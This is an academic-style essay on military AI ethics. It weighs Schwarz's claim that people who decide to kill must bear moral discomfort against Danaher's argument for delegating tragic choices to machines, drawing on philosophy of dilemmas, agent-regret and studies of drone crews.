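Schwarz made an earlier form of the claim in *Humanity-Centric AI for Armed Conflict*, written for an online symposium in 2020. The International Committee of the Red Cross had said that AI must remain a tool that serves people and improves their decisions. Schwarz shared the aim but doubted that AI could be only a tool. She argued that AI classifies things and turns life into data, whereas ethical thinking is slow, complex and "irresolvable". In her view, using AI for ethically difficult tasks, including the identification of possible targets, would mean giving up the uniquely human ability "to weigh, and feel the weight, of a morally difficult decision". She also warned about the "moral relief" that such systems may seem to offer people who must act under great uncertainty.

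In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), Schwarz criticises a style of moral reasoning that treats ethics as a puzzle with a computable answer. Her main example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody sacrifices one. She accepts that Philippa Foot, who devised it, did not mean to prompt so many variations. But she thinks the variations treat the people who may die as interchangeable, and she sees the same pattern in military calculations of acceptable "collateral damage". In her view, this reasoning objectifies both the people who may die, who become data points, and the decision-maker, who becomes a component that administers the calculation.

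She would presumably object to any formula that counts killing a civilian as *k* times as bad as missing a combatant. Such a formula leaves out a great deal and does not determine *k*, but it makes plain that someone has to choose *k*, which is hidden when an officer relies on an unstated hunch. Her objection is therefore stronger against people who treat the result as final than against calculation itself.

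Schwarz wants people to treat ethics as a "relational practice", an open-ended deliberation about how to live with one another. Rules have a place in it, but following them can become routine. She cites the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who observed that people become more attached to having rules than to the content of those rules. Arendt was thinking of how easily people under totalitarian regimes had exchanged one moral code for another. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, a US ethics organisation, Schwarz said that ethical principles now tend to become checklists. She wants them to prompt people to think about their own responsibility "in the face of an unsolvable problem or dilemma".

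She asks how many innocent people an army may kill to achieve a goal, and replies that there is no easy answer and that counting the dead is not enough. She argues that those who decide to kill must wrestle with their responsibility, and that "we must tolerate the discomfort of an irresolvable ethical challenge", even when we work inside a network of machines.

In September 2026 Schwarz offered a basis for this in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay for *Ethics & International Affairs*. She traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin *re* (again) and *spondere* (to pledge). To be responsible, on this account, is to owe an answer to other people, including everyone affected by the use of force. She complains that work on "responsible AI" is mostly about whether a system complies with the law, although lawful acts can be unethical.

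The history of a word cannot prove what responsibility is, but the idea is close to answerability, and it helps her argument by identifying the people to whom a commander owes something. A commander who expects to face the truck driver's family has a reason to find out who is in the truck. But the commander owes the family an honest account of the reasons for the strike, which a person can give without feeling much distress.

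### The argument in four steps

Schwarz does not set out her argument in numbered steps, and given her view of analytic philosophy she might not welcome the attempt. But "must" is a strong word, and the steps show what has to support it:

1. Decisions to kill raise ethical problems that no procedure can resolve.
2. Taking responsibility for such a decision requires a person to weigh it and to feel its weight.
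3. A person who lets a system's output settle the matter does not do this.
4. So those who decide to kill must bear the discomfort of an unresolved problem, and may not use a system to escape it.

### What it means for a problem to have no resolution

A commander could call a problem irresolvable for at least three reasons:

- **Uncertainty.** There is a right answer, but the commander does not know it. The truck carries either rockets or water, and anyone who could look under the tarpaulin would know what to do.
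- **A right answer with a moral remainder.** Something is still owed or regretted after the best available choice. The truck carries rockets that would soon kill dozens of people in a nearby town. The strike is justified, but it also kills two neighbours who threatened nobody.
- **A genuine dilemma.** Whatever the commander does is wrong, even with full information. Suppose the launcher stands against the wall of a clinic. The commander has a duty not to kill the patients and an equally strong duty to protect the town, and cannot fulfil both.

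In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (2026), which is about decisions to go to war, Neil Renic describes the difficulties of war as "mostly irresolvable". He wants leaders to have a "tragic sensibility", which means accepting that foresight is limited, uncertainty is permanent and unchecked ambition is dangerous. Much of this concerns uncertainty, but one of his examples also involves a judgement about goals. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, a good AI system would surely have correctly predicted a quick military victory. The country then fell apart politically. Better data would have improved the forecast, but people still had to decide what would count as success.

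The British philosopher Bernard Williams made an influential case that moral conflict is real in *Ethical Consistency* (1965). When someone holds two conflicting beliefs and learns that one is true, they have no reason to keep the other. But an obligation does not disappear when someone decides to meet a conflicting one instead. In Greek myth, Agamemnon has to sacrifice his daughter or abandon the expedition he commands. Williams thought that Agamemnon might be certain he had acted for the best and still lie awake at night. More information would not relieve his distress, because it would not come from doubt.

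Earl Conee argued in *Against Moral Dilemmas* (1982) that genuine dilemmas are impossible. Applied to the clinic, an argument of this kind runs as follows:

1. Suppose that, all things considered, the commander ought to strike the launcher and also ought not to strike it.
2. Whatever a person ought to do, all things considered, is permissible.
3. Whatever a person ought not to do, all things considered, is not permissible.
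4. So the strike is both permissible and not permissible, which is a contradiction.

On this view, at most one of the commander's two duties is binding in the end, and the other is a serious consideration that is outweighed. If the two balance exactly, the commander may do either. Someone who believes in dilemmas can reject the second step and say that in a tragic situation even the act a person ought to do is wrong. Ruth Barcan Marcus added in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that such conflicts do not make our moral rules inconsistent, because we could obey them all in some possible circumstances. She thought dilemmas give us a reason to arrange our lives and institutions so that fewer arise.

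Schwarz can leave this dispute open. If she relied on genuine dilemmas, her argument would apply only to rare cases like the clinic, and it would be hard to say what the commander should deliberate about when every choice is wrong. Uncertainty alone would not be enough to support her argument, because a more accurate system would reduce the uncertainty and therefore the discomfort.

Her argument depends on the remainder and on the fact that nobody can measure how much two neighbours' lives count against a launcher. Without such a measure, a commander has to deliberate before the strike, and the remainder is a reason to be troubled afterwards, even if the decision was right. Conee could accept both points. They don't show that the problem is irresolvable, since a commander can resolve what to do and still owe the neighbours' families something.

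### Agent-regret and dirty hands

Williams later called one kind of remainder "agent-regret". In *Moral Luck* (1976) he describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Any onlooker would be sorry, but the driver feels something different because he was the one who did it, and he may want to make amends. People will rightly tell him that he was not to blame, but Williams thought we would have some doubts about a driver who accepted this too readily.

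The careful commander whose shell killed a man delivering water is in a similar position to the lorry driver, except that the driver did not mean to hit anyone and the commander meant to destroy the truck. If agent-regret makes sense for the driver, it makes at least as much sense for the commander. Agent-regret implies no guilt, so it is compatible with the commander being blameless. It can also lead to an apology, a payment or a visit, which would matter more to the family than a feeling they cannot see.

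In *Political Action* (1973), Michael Walzer imagines a leader who orders the torture of a captured rebel because the rebel may know where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings. Walzer thinks the leader may be right to give the order and is still guilty of a wrong. In his view, a good leader would feel that guilt and would not pretend to be innocent.

Lukas Filler applies this idea to AI in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter for a Pentagon centre for security studies. Filler says decisions to harm people leave a moral remainder even when they are justified, and that no algorithm can absorb it for the people who decide. But the problem of dirty hands does not fit every strike. Walzer's leader breaks a moral rule he still accepts, whereas a commander who approves a proportionate strike on a rocket launcher may break no such rule. Some philosophers would say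 the strike does not wrong the rocket crew, because they have lost the right not to be attacked.

The two neighbours had lost no such right, and the commander foresaw their deaths, so the remainder is clearest when civilians die. Schwarz makes her claim about decisions to kill in general, so she needs a further reason to include strikes that kill only combatants. She could say that any person's death is a loss worth regretting, whether or not it wrongs them. That is plausible, but it would support a milder discomfort than killing the neighbours warrants.

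Filler also argues that refusing to use AI can dirty a commander's hands. A commander may choose a slower or less discriminating human process because it is familiar, when a tightly constrained AI system could have spared civilians. That commander has accepted avoidable deaths to feel morally safe. If Filler is right that every option leaves a moral remainder, the mere existence of one is not a reason to reject AI.

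### Whether taking responsibility requires discomfort

Schwarz asks people both to weigh a decision and to feel its weight, but a person can do one without the other, as two imagined commanders show. A calm commander reads the note about the unchecked buildings, asks for a second source, thinks about who lives on the street, and concludes that the danger to the town justifies the strike. She can explain why she accepted two expected deaths and how many would have made her refuse. She stays composed throughout and sleeps well that night. An anguished commander, who hates the thought of killing anyone, presses the button quickly to get the moment over with, without ever reading the note.

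If each strike killed a man delivering water, his family would have much more to hold against the anguished commander than the calm one. The calm commander has taken responsibility better by any ordinary standard. So strong discomfort is not enough for taking responsibility, and it does not seem necessary either.

A person can be responsible for a decision without feeling discomfort about it. Filler points out that under US Navy Regulations a captain is responsible for her ship even if her crew negligently cause a collision while she is asleep in her cabin, weighing and feeling nothing. Schwarz can accept this because she distinguishes having moral responsibility from taking it, and her claim about discomfort is best read as being about taking it.

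On Lucy Suchman's account of judgement, the calm commander does what responsibility requires and the anguished one avoids it. She told Holland Michel that people judge in an "open world", where a soldier may have to know what fresh laundry in a window means while also wanting his teammates to survive. She calls the considerations in such decisions "irreducibly qualitative" and says that no computation can produce a perfect outcome. The person is making a judgement, she says, "and that's where the moral responsibility comes from." Her remark cannot explain all moral responsibility, since people are also responsible for failures that involve no difficult judgement, such as copying a map reference wrongly.

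In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka argues for a closer connection between responsibility and feeling. She writes about judges, doctors and citizens, and sets war apart. She says that when a court sends someone to prison for life, somebody has to bear the weight of that judgement, even if it is correct. People are entitled to what Stephen Darwall calls "recognition respect" simply as human moral agents, and in Susienka's view a judge who only reports a program's conclusion denies the defendant this respect. The judge must endorse the sentence as her own, for this particular person, aware of what it will mean for their life. Susienka adds that such a decision "ought not leave us cold".

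This worry differs from the responsibility gap because it remains when nobody has made a mistake. Only part of it applies to war. Doctors have special duties to their patients, usually have time to think, and can explain a decision to the person it affects. A commander has no such relationship with the truck driver, who will never hear the decision. But the driver is still entitled to recognition respect, and the commander's role includes duties towards civilians. The requirement to endorse the killing of these particular people as one's own decision still applies. The calm commander can meet it, because doing so takes attention and honesty more than distress.

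Susienka also says that people deserve a judgement about their own case, not a report about people who resemble them. Her supporting claim, that probabilities give no information about an individual case, is too strong, because a human scout who recognises a launcher also relies on what launchers usually look like. Her demand makes better sense as a duty to look for facts about this truck that the general figures leave out, such as a regular water delivery.

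She allows for exceptions. People who have suffered under biased courts may prefer an AI judge, and she would not necessarily stop them. People who live near a rocket launcher might similarly prefer an accurate system to a commander who takes them more seriously but makes more mistakes.

Discomfort could still be evidence that a person has taken a decision seriously, as Filler suggests when he calls guilt and hesitation indicators of responsibility. But it is poor evidence on its own, because Claude Eatherly's guilt over Hiroshima was out of proportion to his part in it, and feelings vary with temperament, tiredness and experience.

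We can learn more from the absence of any discomfort, as Williams's doubts about the lorry driver suggest. If a commander learns that the truck carried water and feels nothing, then or later, we may reasonably wonder whether they ever saw the driver as a person. Even this inference can be wrong, because people in shock may feel nothing for a while and soldiers train themselves to stay composed.

Filler discusses drugs and implants that might suppress fear, hesitation or remorse. A soldier who *cannot* be troubled by killing has lost a capacity that the calm commander still has. If the commander learned that there were children in the house, she would be troubled and would change her mind. Taking responsibility seems to require this capacity to be moved by the right facts, but it does not require her to be distressed whenever she approves a strike.

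### Discomfort as a safeguard

Discomfort might prevent careless killing, even if it is not part of taking responsibility. The legal scholar Joanna Wilson argues in *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), an essay for the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog, that emotions such as empathy are an important check on violence. She says military decision-making "is, and ought to be, difficult", and cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks combatants should always feel deep inhibitions about attacking non-combatants.

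Wilson acknowledges the objection that emotions also lead to revenge killings and deliberate cruelty. She replies that we cannot solve the problems of the human condition by reducing human input. But her opponents need only show that machines would reduce some of the harm. Heller expects combat using machines to eventually be more humane than combat between soldiers, while Schwarz and Renic expect the reverse. They disagree about what will happen in real wars, and appealing to the moral value of empathy cannot settle that.

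It also matters which emotion a person feels. Fear for their own lives probably contributed to the Vincennes crew's decision to shoot down an airliner, whereas a reluctance to kill would have discouraged it. Sympathy can also be biased. Susienka quotes the scholar Nassim JafariNaimi on a version of the trolley problem in which a bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a fat man in front of it. JafariNaimi suggests replacing him with "My fat teenage brother", which makes it much harder to think of him as a heavy object. But a commander is not entitled to value a brother's life more than a stranger's.

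There is little direct evidence on whether discomfort makes people more careful when a machine gives advice. In the drone simulation by Holbrook and colleagues, volunteers who saw pictures of children and strike damage did not reliably resist the robot's bad advice. But the researchers did not compare these volunteers with people who saw no pictures, so the images may have helped somewhat. A useful test would measure whether people who feel more uneasy catch more of a system's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct warnings.

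Discomfort can act as a safeguard only if the person who feels it can act on it. Filler notes that drone operators who watch people for long periods can suffer moral injury. Their suffering does not slow a campaign if their superiors set the number of strikes. He also describes "moral car washing", in which senior leaders shift accountability to those below them by claiming to have known or controlled too little. Discomfort can fall on subordinates in the same way. A junior operator may be haunted by a strike while the official who set the pace sees only a monthly total. If discomfort is supposed to restrain killing, that official needs to feel it most.

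### Consulting a system and still deciding

A commander can use a system without letting its output settle the matter. Suppose the software gives a 90 per cent chance that a truck is a rocket launcher and estimates that a strike would kill two bystanders. The commander asks about the assumptions behind the casualty estimate and learns that a school nearby closes at three o'clock. After weighing the risk to the children against the danger of leaving the launcher alone, the commander decides to wait. The system provided some of the facts, but the commander did the moral deliberation and so met the demand that Schwarz makes in her 2025 essay.

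Her 2020 essay sets a stricter standard, because she counts even the use of AI to identify possible targets as an abdication. That goes too far, since identifying a launcher is largely a factual task, and a commander who uses radar to find one has not given up moral judgement.

She could reply that the screen influences the deliberation before it starts. It shows the object as a "rocket carrier" and the neighbours as "2", and a commander may weigh those labels conscientiously without thinking about the people. Filler similarly warns against using machine output as "moral insulation". Confidence scores and procedural checks come between a leader and the killing, so the leader experiences it as technically authorised. An estimate can also leave out the harm that matters most. Filler's example is a religious site, where software can calculate the physical damage but not what the loss would mean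 to the people who worship there.

One way to tell whether a commander has deliberated is to ask whether they would have held fire if the system had predicted ten deaths, or if the launcher had already fired its last rocket. A commander who weighed the strike can answer and give reasons. One who can say only that the two predicted deaths were under the limit has applied the limit without deliberating, and shows the attachment to having a rule that Arendt described. This can happen as easily with a printed table of limits as with AI.

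Filler and Schwarz fear the same thing but disagree about how much AI changes. Filler thinks the structure of responsibility stays as it was, because rifles never had intentions either, and the intent always came from people. He sees no difference between accepting an algorithm's recommendation without question and ordering fire on an unverified report. He even thinks detailed computer records can make it easier to hold commanders to account. His remedy is better commanders. He says a commander who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable has not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

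Schwarz doubts that people who work inside such systems will keep questioning them. The experiments on advice partly support both Schwarz and Filler, because people's resistance to bad advice depended heavily on whether they could check it. Filler's remedy is therefore realistic only where commanders have something to check and enough time to check it.

### When there are only seconds

Schwarz calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible with ethical deliberation". The hardest case for her demand is the disputed account of Lavender, in which Israeli officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name. Renic cites this account as a warning about "action bias", the tendency to do something when doing nothing would be better. Football goalkeepers show this bias when they dive for a penalty instead of staying still.

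An officer with twenty seconds to decide on a strike could feel dread at the seriousness of the decision, but would not have time to find out who the target is, who lives with him, or whether the danger he poses could justify their deaths.

The pace of review is largely a choice. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day could check 37,000 names, the largest number in the officers' account, in under three days at 20 seconds a name, or in about 77 days at ten minutes a name. An army that wanted ten minutes for each name could assign more reviewers, consider fewer people or take longer, but the crew of a ship with a missile coming towards it has none of these options.

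It makes no sense to blame an operator for not deliberating if there was no time to do so. The demand then falls on whoever could have arranged things differently. Filler says that as the time to react shrinks, responsibility moves "upstream" to the people who write the rules of engagement and decide what a system may do. Renic wants institutions to preserve some slack, despite the inefficiency, so that people have room to weigh political, legal and moral considerations. Marcus's advice about dilemmas also applies, since an army that expects its staff to face terrible choices in seconds has a duty to reduce how many of them arise.

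Moving the deliberation to an earlier stage creates a problem on Schwarz's own terms. A planner who decides in March that a system may recommend strikes on launchers in certain districts is thinking about a category. The planner is not considering the man who delivers water there in June as an individual, so nobody has made the judgement about his own case that Susienka thinks people deserve. This is a serious problem when the system produces a list of people to kill, though it matters little when a ship's gun shoots down a missile.

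When a strike can wait, approving each person's death in 20 seconds fails to meet Schwarz's demand, and those who chose that pace bear most of the fault. When waiting would let the enemy kill, as with the soldier on the rooftop, careful planning may be the most anyone can offer, and the person who has to act may still feel agent-regret.

Schwarz wants armies to resist the pressure for speed and scale, and to ask more of the people who fight with AI. Her argument supports these demands better than it supports the demand for discomfort. An army would meet most of her concerns if it gave its staff time, information and real permission to refuse, even if some staff stayed calm. Keeping the same pace and only expecting operators to feel worse would protect nobody, and it might harm the operators. The philosopher John Danaher goes further and thinks that people sometimes have good reason to let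 a machine make tragic choices for them.

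## Whether people should be spared the burden of tragic choices

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) agrees with Schwarz that many choices leave a moral remainder whatever a person does. But he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that people should sometimes let a machine choose so that nobody has to bear that remainder.

### Three ways of coping

Danaher calls a choice tragic when moral obligations or values conflict and no decision can reconcile them. One of his examples is a doctor who can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. He gives two reasons to think such choices are common. Values such as freedom, security and health do not seem to fit on a single scale, so a gain in one does not cancel a loss in another. People are also unique, so saving one patient does not meet the doctor's obligation to the other. He says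 readers who doubt this can still follow his argument, because a choice that only seems tragic is also a burden.

He thinks people cope with these choices in three ways, and that each has costs.

- **Illusionism** means persuading oneself that the choice is not tragic, like a commander who believes that a strike below the casualty limit raises no moral question. It keeps people cheerful and able to act. But it depends on ignoring the truth, and it may collapse when they see the consequences.
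- **Delegation** means letting someone or something else choose. Two farmers who disagree about how to divide a field fairly can ask an arbitrator, and then they need not settle it themselves. The burden may simply pass to another person, however. Facebook's content moderators look at traumatising material so that other users don't have to, and reports describe the job as very stressful. People who delegate too much may also lose the ability to make moral judgements.
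- **Responsibilisation** means making the choice oneself and living with it, as Schwarz demands. It is honest and develops moral agency. But it can cause great distress, and other people may unfairly blame the person for a conflict that had no good solution.

### Delegating to something that cannot suffer

Danaher's main argument builds on this comparison:

1. People often face tragic choices, and every way of coping with them has costs.
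2. Someone who delegates a tragic choice to another person passes on the distress as well.
3. Present-day machines cannot feel distress, so delegating to a machine avoids this cost.
4. The saving disappears if people then trace the machine's choice back to a human and hold that human responsible for it.
5. So people should sometimes delegate tragic choices to machines and welcome the responsibility gap that results.

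The responsibility gap he wants mainly concerns the future. People would stop thinking that anyone has a duty to make the choice and bear its moral burden, so blame afterwards would be inappropriate.

He limits the argument to tragic choices. He thinks people should delegate only when they are confident that the system is reliable and engages with the competing values, and that they should keep enough choices for themselves to maintain their moral skills. He admits that choosing between delegation and responsibility is itself a tragic choice, which he calls a "meta-tragedy".

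Danaher's examples are ventilators, hospital budgets and content moderation. He mentions war only when he summarises Sparrow, and he does not extend the argument to killing in war. In a 2022 review for Jotwell, Rebecca Crootof wrote that similar arguments could be made for drone operators and others who sift through painful material, though she expected to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps. Her comparison is about the harm of watching, which an army could reduce by using software to spare analysts hours of distressing footage while still leaving the decision to strike with a person.

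Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) defend responsibility gaps on broader grounds. They imagine a parent whose daughter, Anna, is in hospital after a fight. Nobody will ever find out whether Anna attacked the other person or defended herself, but the parent still has reason to hope that she did not start it. Munch and colleagues conclude that being responsible for a wrong makes a person's life go worse, even without guilt or punishment. If people and an AI system would make equally many mistakes, this gives some reason to prefer the AI, because fewer people would become wrongdoers.

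This argument does not depend on a tragic choice or a distressed decision-maker, so it could apply to an ordinary targeting error. But Munch and colleagues claim only that it is one reason among others, and they acknowledge that victims may need redress and an explanation. In targeting, it could at most decide between a system and a human staff when both put civilians at equal risk. It also does not help an official who fields a system carelessly, because that official has already done wrong.

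### Which strikes are tragic choices

The strike on the water truck was a factual mistake, not a tragic choice. Better evidence would have prevented it, and the case for using software there is that it would be more accurate, which doesn't depend on a responsibility gap. The launcher against the wall of a clinic is a better example of a tragic choice, as is a justified strike that will kill two neighbours.

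In those cases, however, Danaher's reliability requirement is very hard to meet, because testers cannot check a system's value judgements the way they can check its facts. Danaher could reply that a tragic choice has no correct answer, so the system only needs to take all the competing values into account. But a system could do that and still give the patients' lives almost no weight. Somebody would have to decide that this was too little, and so make the moral judgement that delegation was supposed to spare them.

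Danaher considers whether a lottery could spare people this burden without AI. He accepts lotteries when the claims are evenly balanced, as when three sailors on a sinking raft draw lots to decide who goes overboard. When the claims are unequal or very numerous, he thinks people need a system that weighs them.

The raft also differs from a strike in ways that matter for delegation. All three sailors share the risk and may benefit from the draw, while the launcher's neighbours bear a risk mainly for others' benefit. A doctor with two patients and one ventilator has to choose, whereas a commander can usually hold fire. If the launcher is about to fire on a town, the commander's position is closer to the doctor's. Without such an emergency, reluctance to strike may reflect a good reason not to.

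### Who sets the weights

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that anyone can escape responsibility by delegating to a machine. In an example based on his work, hospital managers let a machine divide their budget among treatments, and something goes wrong. They would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, so it is hard to see why using the machine should change that.

Danaher replies that people can be blameless for delegating a decision even when the resulting choice is regrettable, just as the farmers are not to blame for the arbitrator's ruling. He also thinks that people who appreciate how tragic such choices are should be slow to blame anyone for them, and that it is often unfair to hold anybody responsible for the outcome, whether or not the choice was delegated.

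This is a reasonable answer about blame. But the farmers can ask the arbitrator for reasons, and the arbitrator decided how to weigh their claims. In a targeting system, an official or developer has to set the casualty limit and the confidence threshold, so delegation moves much of the choice to that person. This may be an improvement, because an official in an office has time to consult lawyers and other experts. But that person still faces a tragic choice, which now affects many strikes instead of one.

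Danaher partly accepts this. He discusses COMPAS, a program that some American states used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The debate that followed showed that no such score can satisfy every plausible measure of fairness at once. Programmers must therefore choose which measure to sacrifice, and writing the choice into code makes it harder to ignore. Danaher answers that designers can also build systems that don't reveal how they weigh competing considerations, and that this opacity is sometimes an advantage because it spares people the burden.

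This part of Danaher's case is the least convincing when applied to lethal targeting. He requires that a system engage with the competing values, but users cannot be confident that it does if its designers have deliberately hidden how it balances them. An official who orders an opaque system to avoid knowing how it weighs harm to civilians has still made a moral choice, and deserves blame for making it in deliberate ignorance.

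The argument also fits decision-support systems badly because a person still approves each strike. If the software has in effect made the choice, that person may bear the distress and blame for a decision they hardly made. To spare them, an army could remove the approval step, which would make the system an autonomous weapon. The army could instead tell approvers the choice is not theirs, but then they would have little reason to check it.

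### What the families can still ask for

For serious harm that nobody foresaw, Danaher suggests social insurance funds, which would compensate victims without holding an individual liable. The truck driver's family might receive money sooner from such a fund than from a court. But Danaher also cites a European Commission report that distinguishes having nobody to compensate victims from having nobody to publicly account for the harm, and a fund solves only the first problem.

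Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe a wrong they call "agency laundering", in which people use a technology to obscure their responsibility and keep others from demanding an explanation. Danaher discusses one of their examples, in which Facebook's automated system helped advertisers place antisemitic advertisements. Facebook promised changes but denied responsibility on the grounds that the system was complex.

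Danaher replies that if nobody ought to be responsible for a tragic choice, delegating it doesn't let anyone escape responsibility they should bear. He also wants institutions to discuss openly, before they delegate, whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits outweigh the loss of human agency. The first reply works only for blame. A family may accept that nobody deserves punishment and still want to know why the army thought the strike was worth their relative's life. Open discussion requires officials who can state their reasons, so the family would have somebody to ask, and with that safeguard Danaher's argument is compatible with answerability.

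A computer record would not be enough. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences. The family could learn from a log that the software was 91 per cent confident, but only a person could explain to them why that seemed high enough.

### What blame is good for

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, questions whether the practice of holding people responsible is worth protecting. Gogoshin finds that its two main purposes are to encourage people to behave responsibly, so that they harm others less often, and to get wrongdoers to make amends, for example by apologising or paying compensation.

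Blame often serves these purposes badly. Gogoshin takes an example from the philosopher Bruce Waller, who says that Toyota in its early years fired workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small defects, which grew into large ones. Toyota later began to treat finding a defect as a contribution and to look for its deeper causes, and its cars became known for their quality. Waller says that errors in air traffic control also fell sharply after a similar change.

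The same could be true of a targeting staff. An analyst who expects to be punished for an outdated file has a reason to keep quiet about it, and the next strike may depend on that file. An army that wants to hear about its mistakes should probably promise not to punish people who report honest ones.

But Toyota's managers had a strong interest in finding defects, because customers could buy from a competitor. People who live near a target have no such influence over the army that may kill them. Gogoshin would give "legitimate stakeholders" control before anyone deploys an AI system, including full information about its error rates and the chance to refuse consent. Hospital patients could plausibly have this role. In war, the civilians with the most at stake often live in enemy territory, and nobody will ask for their consent. An explanation after a strike may be the only thing they can demand,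 so answerability matters more in war than in a factory. Answerability need not involve blame that makes people hide mistakes.

### The evidence from drone crews

How much harm Danaher's proposal could prevent depends on how much these decisions harm the people who make them. The best evidence comes from drone crews, who may watch a person for days, take part in killing them, and then drive home. Most studies have measured post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) rather than moral injury. The two overlap, but fear and flashbacks are typical of PTSD, while moral injury involves more guilt, shame and alienation. An operator who is never in danger may also not meet the formal criteria for PTSD, however guilty they feel.

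Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-traumatic stress disorder among U.S. Army drone operators*, compared 2,856 enlisted drone operators with the other soldiers in a group of 678,548. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the operators were 34 per cent less likely to be diagnosed with PTSD over time. The operators were also 35 per cent less likely to be screened, which may explain some of the gap. Among soldiers who were screened, the operators' scores did not differ significantly from those of the others.

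Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019) found that 6.15 per cent of US Air Force drone personnel met the symptom criteria for PTSD. The risk was higher among those who had witnessed more events in which bystanders died, and among those who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. The study cannot establish that feeling responsible caused the symptoms, because people who are already unwell may judge themselves more harshly.

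Other comparisons suggest that distance does little to protect crews. Huntington and Eckert report that drone operators suffer PTSD at the same rate as pilots of manned aircraft. In their review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, the Chinese military doctors Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) say that operators who carry out strikes feel more guilt and shame than those who only conduct surveillance, though their rates of diagnosed PTSD may be similar. Intelligence analysts, whose work is closest to that of people who use targeting software, may suffer as well. According to Tennies (2019), almost a quarter of analysts who support remote operations have mental health injuries, a category much broader than moral injury.

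The US government has recognised how little it knows about the psychological effects of drone work on operators and analysts. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) describes a provision that would require the Pentagon to study moral injury and other conditions in both groups and compare them with aircrews and with combat troops who do not fly. The results would be due a year after the bill became law.

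### Conscientious centaurs

If killing injures the people who do it, handing more of it to machines might spare them. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, thinks that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if such weapons did the killing, though he doubts that people should hand over that burden. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar go further and treat protecting soldiers from such trauma as an ethical reason to use the weapons.

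Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, argues that the machines could cause moral injury instead. The title comes from Scharre's image of a human-machine team as a centaur. Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks people in such a team can become morally "enmeshed" with the machine and feel responsible for what it does. He gives three reasons.

The philosopher Bruno Latour held that a person and a tool form a new collective agent when they pursue a goal together. Alexander compares this with the Marines' creed about the rifle, in which the Marine and the weapon "become part of each other". A Marine cannot control a bullet after firing it but still feels responsible for whom it hits.

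Another reason is that soldiers treat machines as companions. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for some of the destroyed ones, and occasionally risked their lives to protect them. Alexander thinks someone who sees a robot as a teammate, or as an extension of their own body, may also feel implicated when it kills wrongly.

Alexander also uses moral luck, the idea that people may face moral judgement for things partly outside their control. In Williams's example, a lorry driver feels terrible about hitting a child he could not have avoided. Alexander expects the owner of a self-driving car to feel much the same if the car kills a pedestrian while they are only a passenger, and he expects this of the operator of an autonomous weapon too. He also cites Galliott's suggestion that losing control over a killing could itself injure an operator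 who believes it was wrong.

The comparison with moral luck is the most persuasive of the three because it needs no theory about people merging with machines. Users may feel affection for bomb-disposal robots because the robots save their lives, and a list of targets on a screen is unlikely to inspire the same feeling. Alexander calls his work a theoretical exploration and says that the only data come from drone crews, who still make the decisions themselves. In an experiment by Faas and colleagues, volunteers guiding a delivery drone felt less responsible when the AI left them just one action. This suggests that delegation can sometimes relieve people, although nobody died in the experiment.

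If Alexander is right, Danaher's proposal would spare decision-makers less of the burden than Danaher hopes. Danaher could answer that decision-makers feel guilty partly because society expects someone to take responsibility for every tragic outcome, and that machines could help to change this expectation. Such a change might comfort a hospital manager who never meets the patients, but it seems less likely to comfort an operator who has watched a strike kill a child.

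### Moral self-indulgence

A commander who insists on feeling the weight of every killing may be too concerned with their own conscience. Williams examined this charge in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976). Utilitarians had accused people who refuse to do something terrible, even to prevent something worse, of caring most about avoiding guilt themselves. Williams thought the charge was fair only when a person's concern had shifted from other people to their image of themselves as a caring person.

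The charge of self-indulgence would fit a commander who rejected a system that would save civilians because using it made killing feel too easy, but it does not fit Schwarz, who is concerned about the people at risk because these systems may, Schwarz fears, make armies kill more readily. An army would also be self-indulgent if it adopted a less accurate system to spare its officers distress, because it would be putting their peace of mind ahead of other people's lives.

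In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a case in which taking responsibility does not look self-indulgent. In 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so he authorised his men to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He had good evidence and may not deserve blame, but telling his commander gave his superiors a clear account and made it harder to blame the men who had trusted his order. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports, though he opposes letting it make lethal decisions in close ground combat.

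### Whether the burden restrains anyone

*AI and the responsibility gap* (2023), a reader's letter in The Irish Times, gives the old example of firing squads, whose members could ease their guilt by reflecting that they might not have shot the victim. The letter presents this as a deliberate responsibility gap with a good effect. The uncertainty helped soldiers who had no say in the sentence, but it presumably also made executions easier to carry out. Whether that was good depends on whether the prisoner should have died. Similar relief for targeting staff would make both justified and unjustified strikes easier.

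Danaher's case is strongest if the distress serves no purpose, and much weaker if it prevents wrongful deaths. The research on drone crews cannot settle this because it measured the crews' health, not how many people they killed wrongly. Huntington and Eckert challenge the expectation that people would kill from a distance without remorse, but remorse after a strike is not evidence that the crew showed restraint beforehand.

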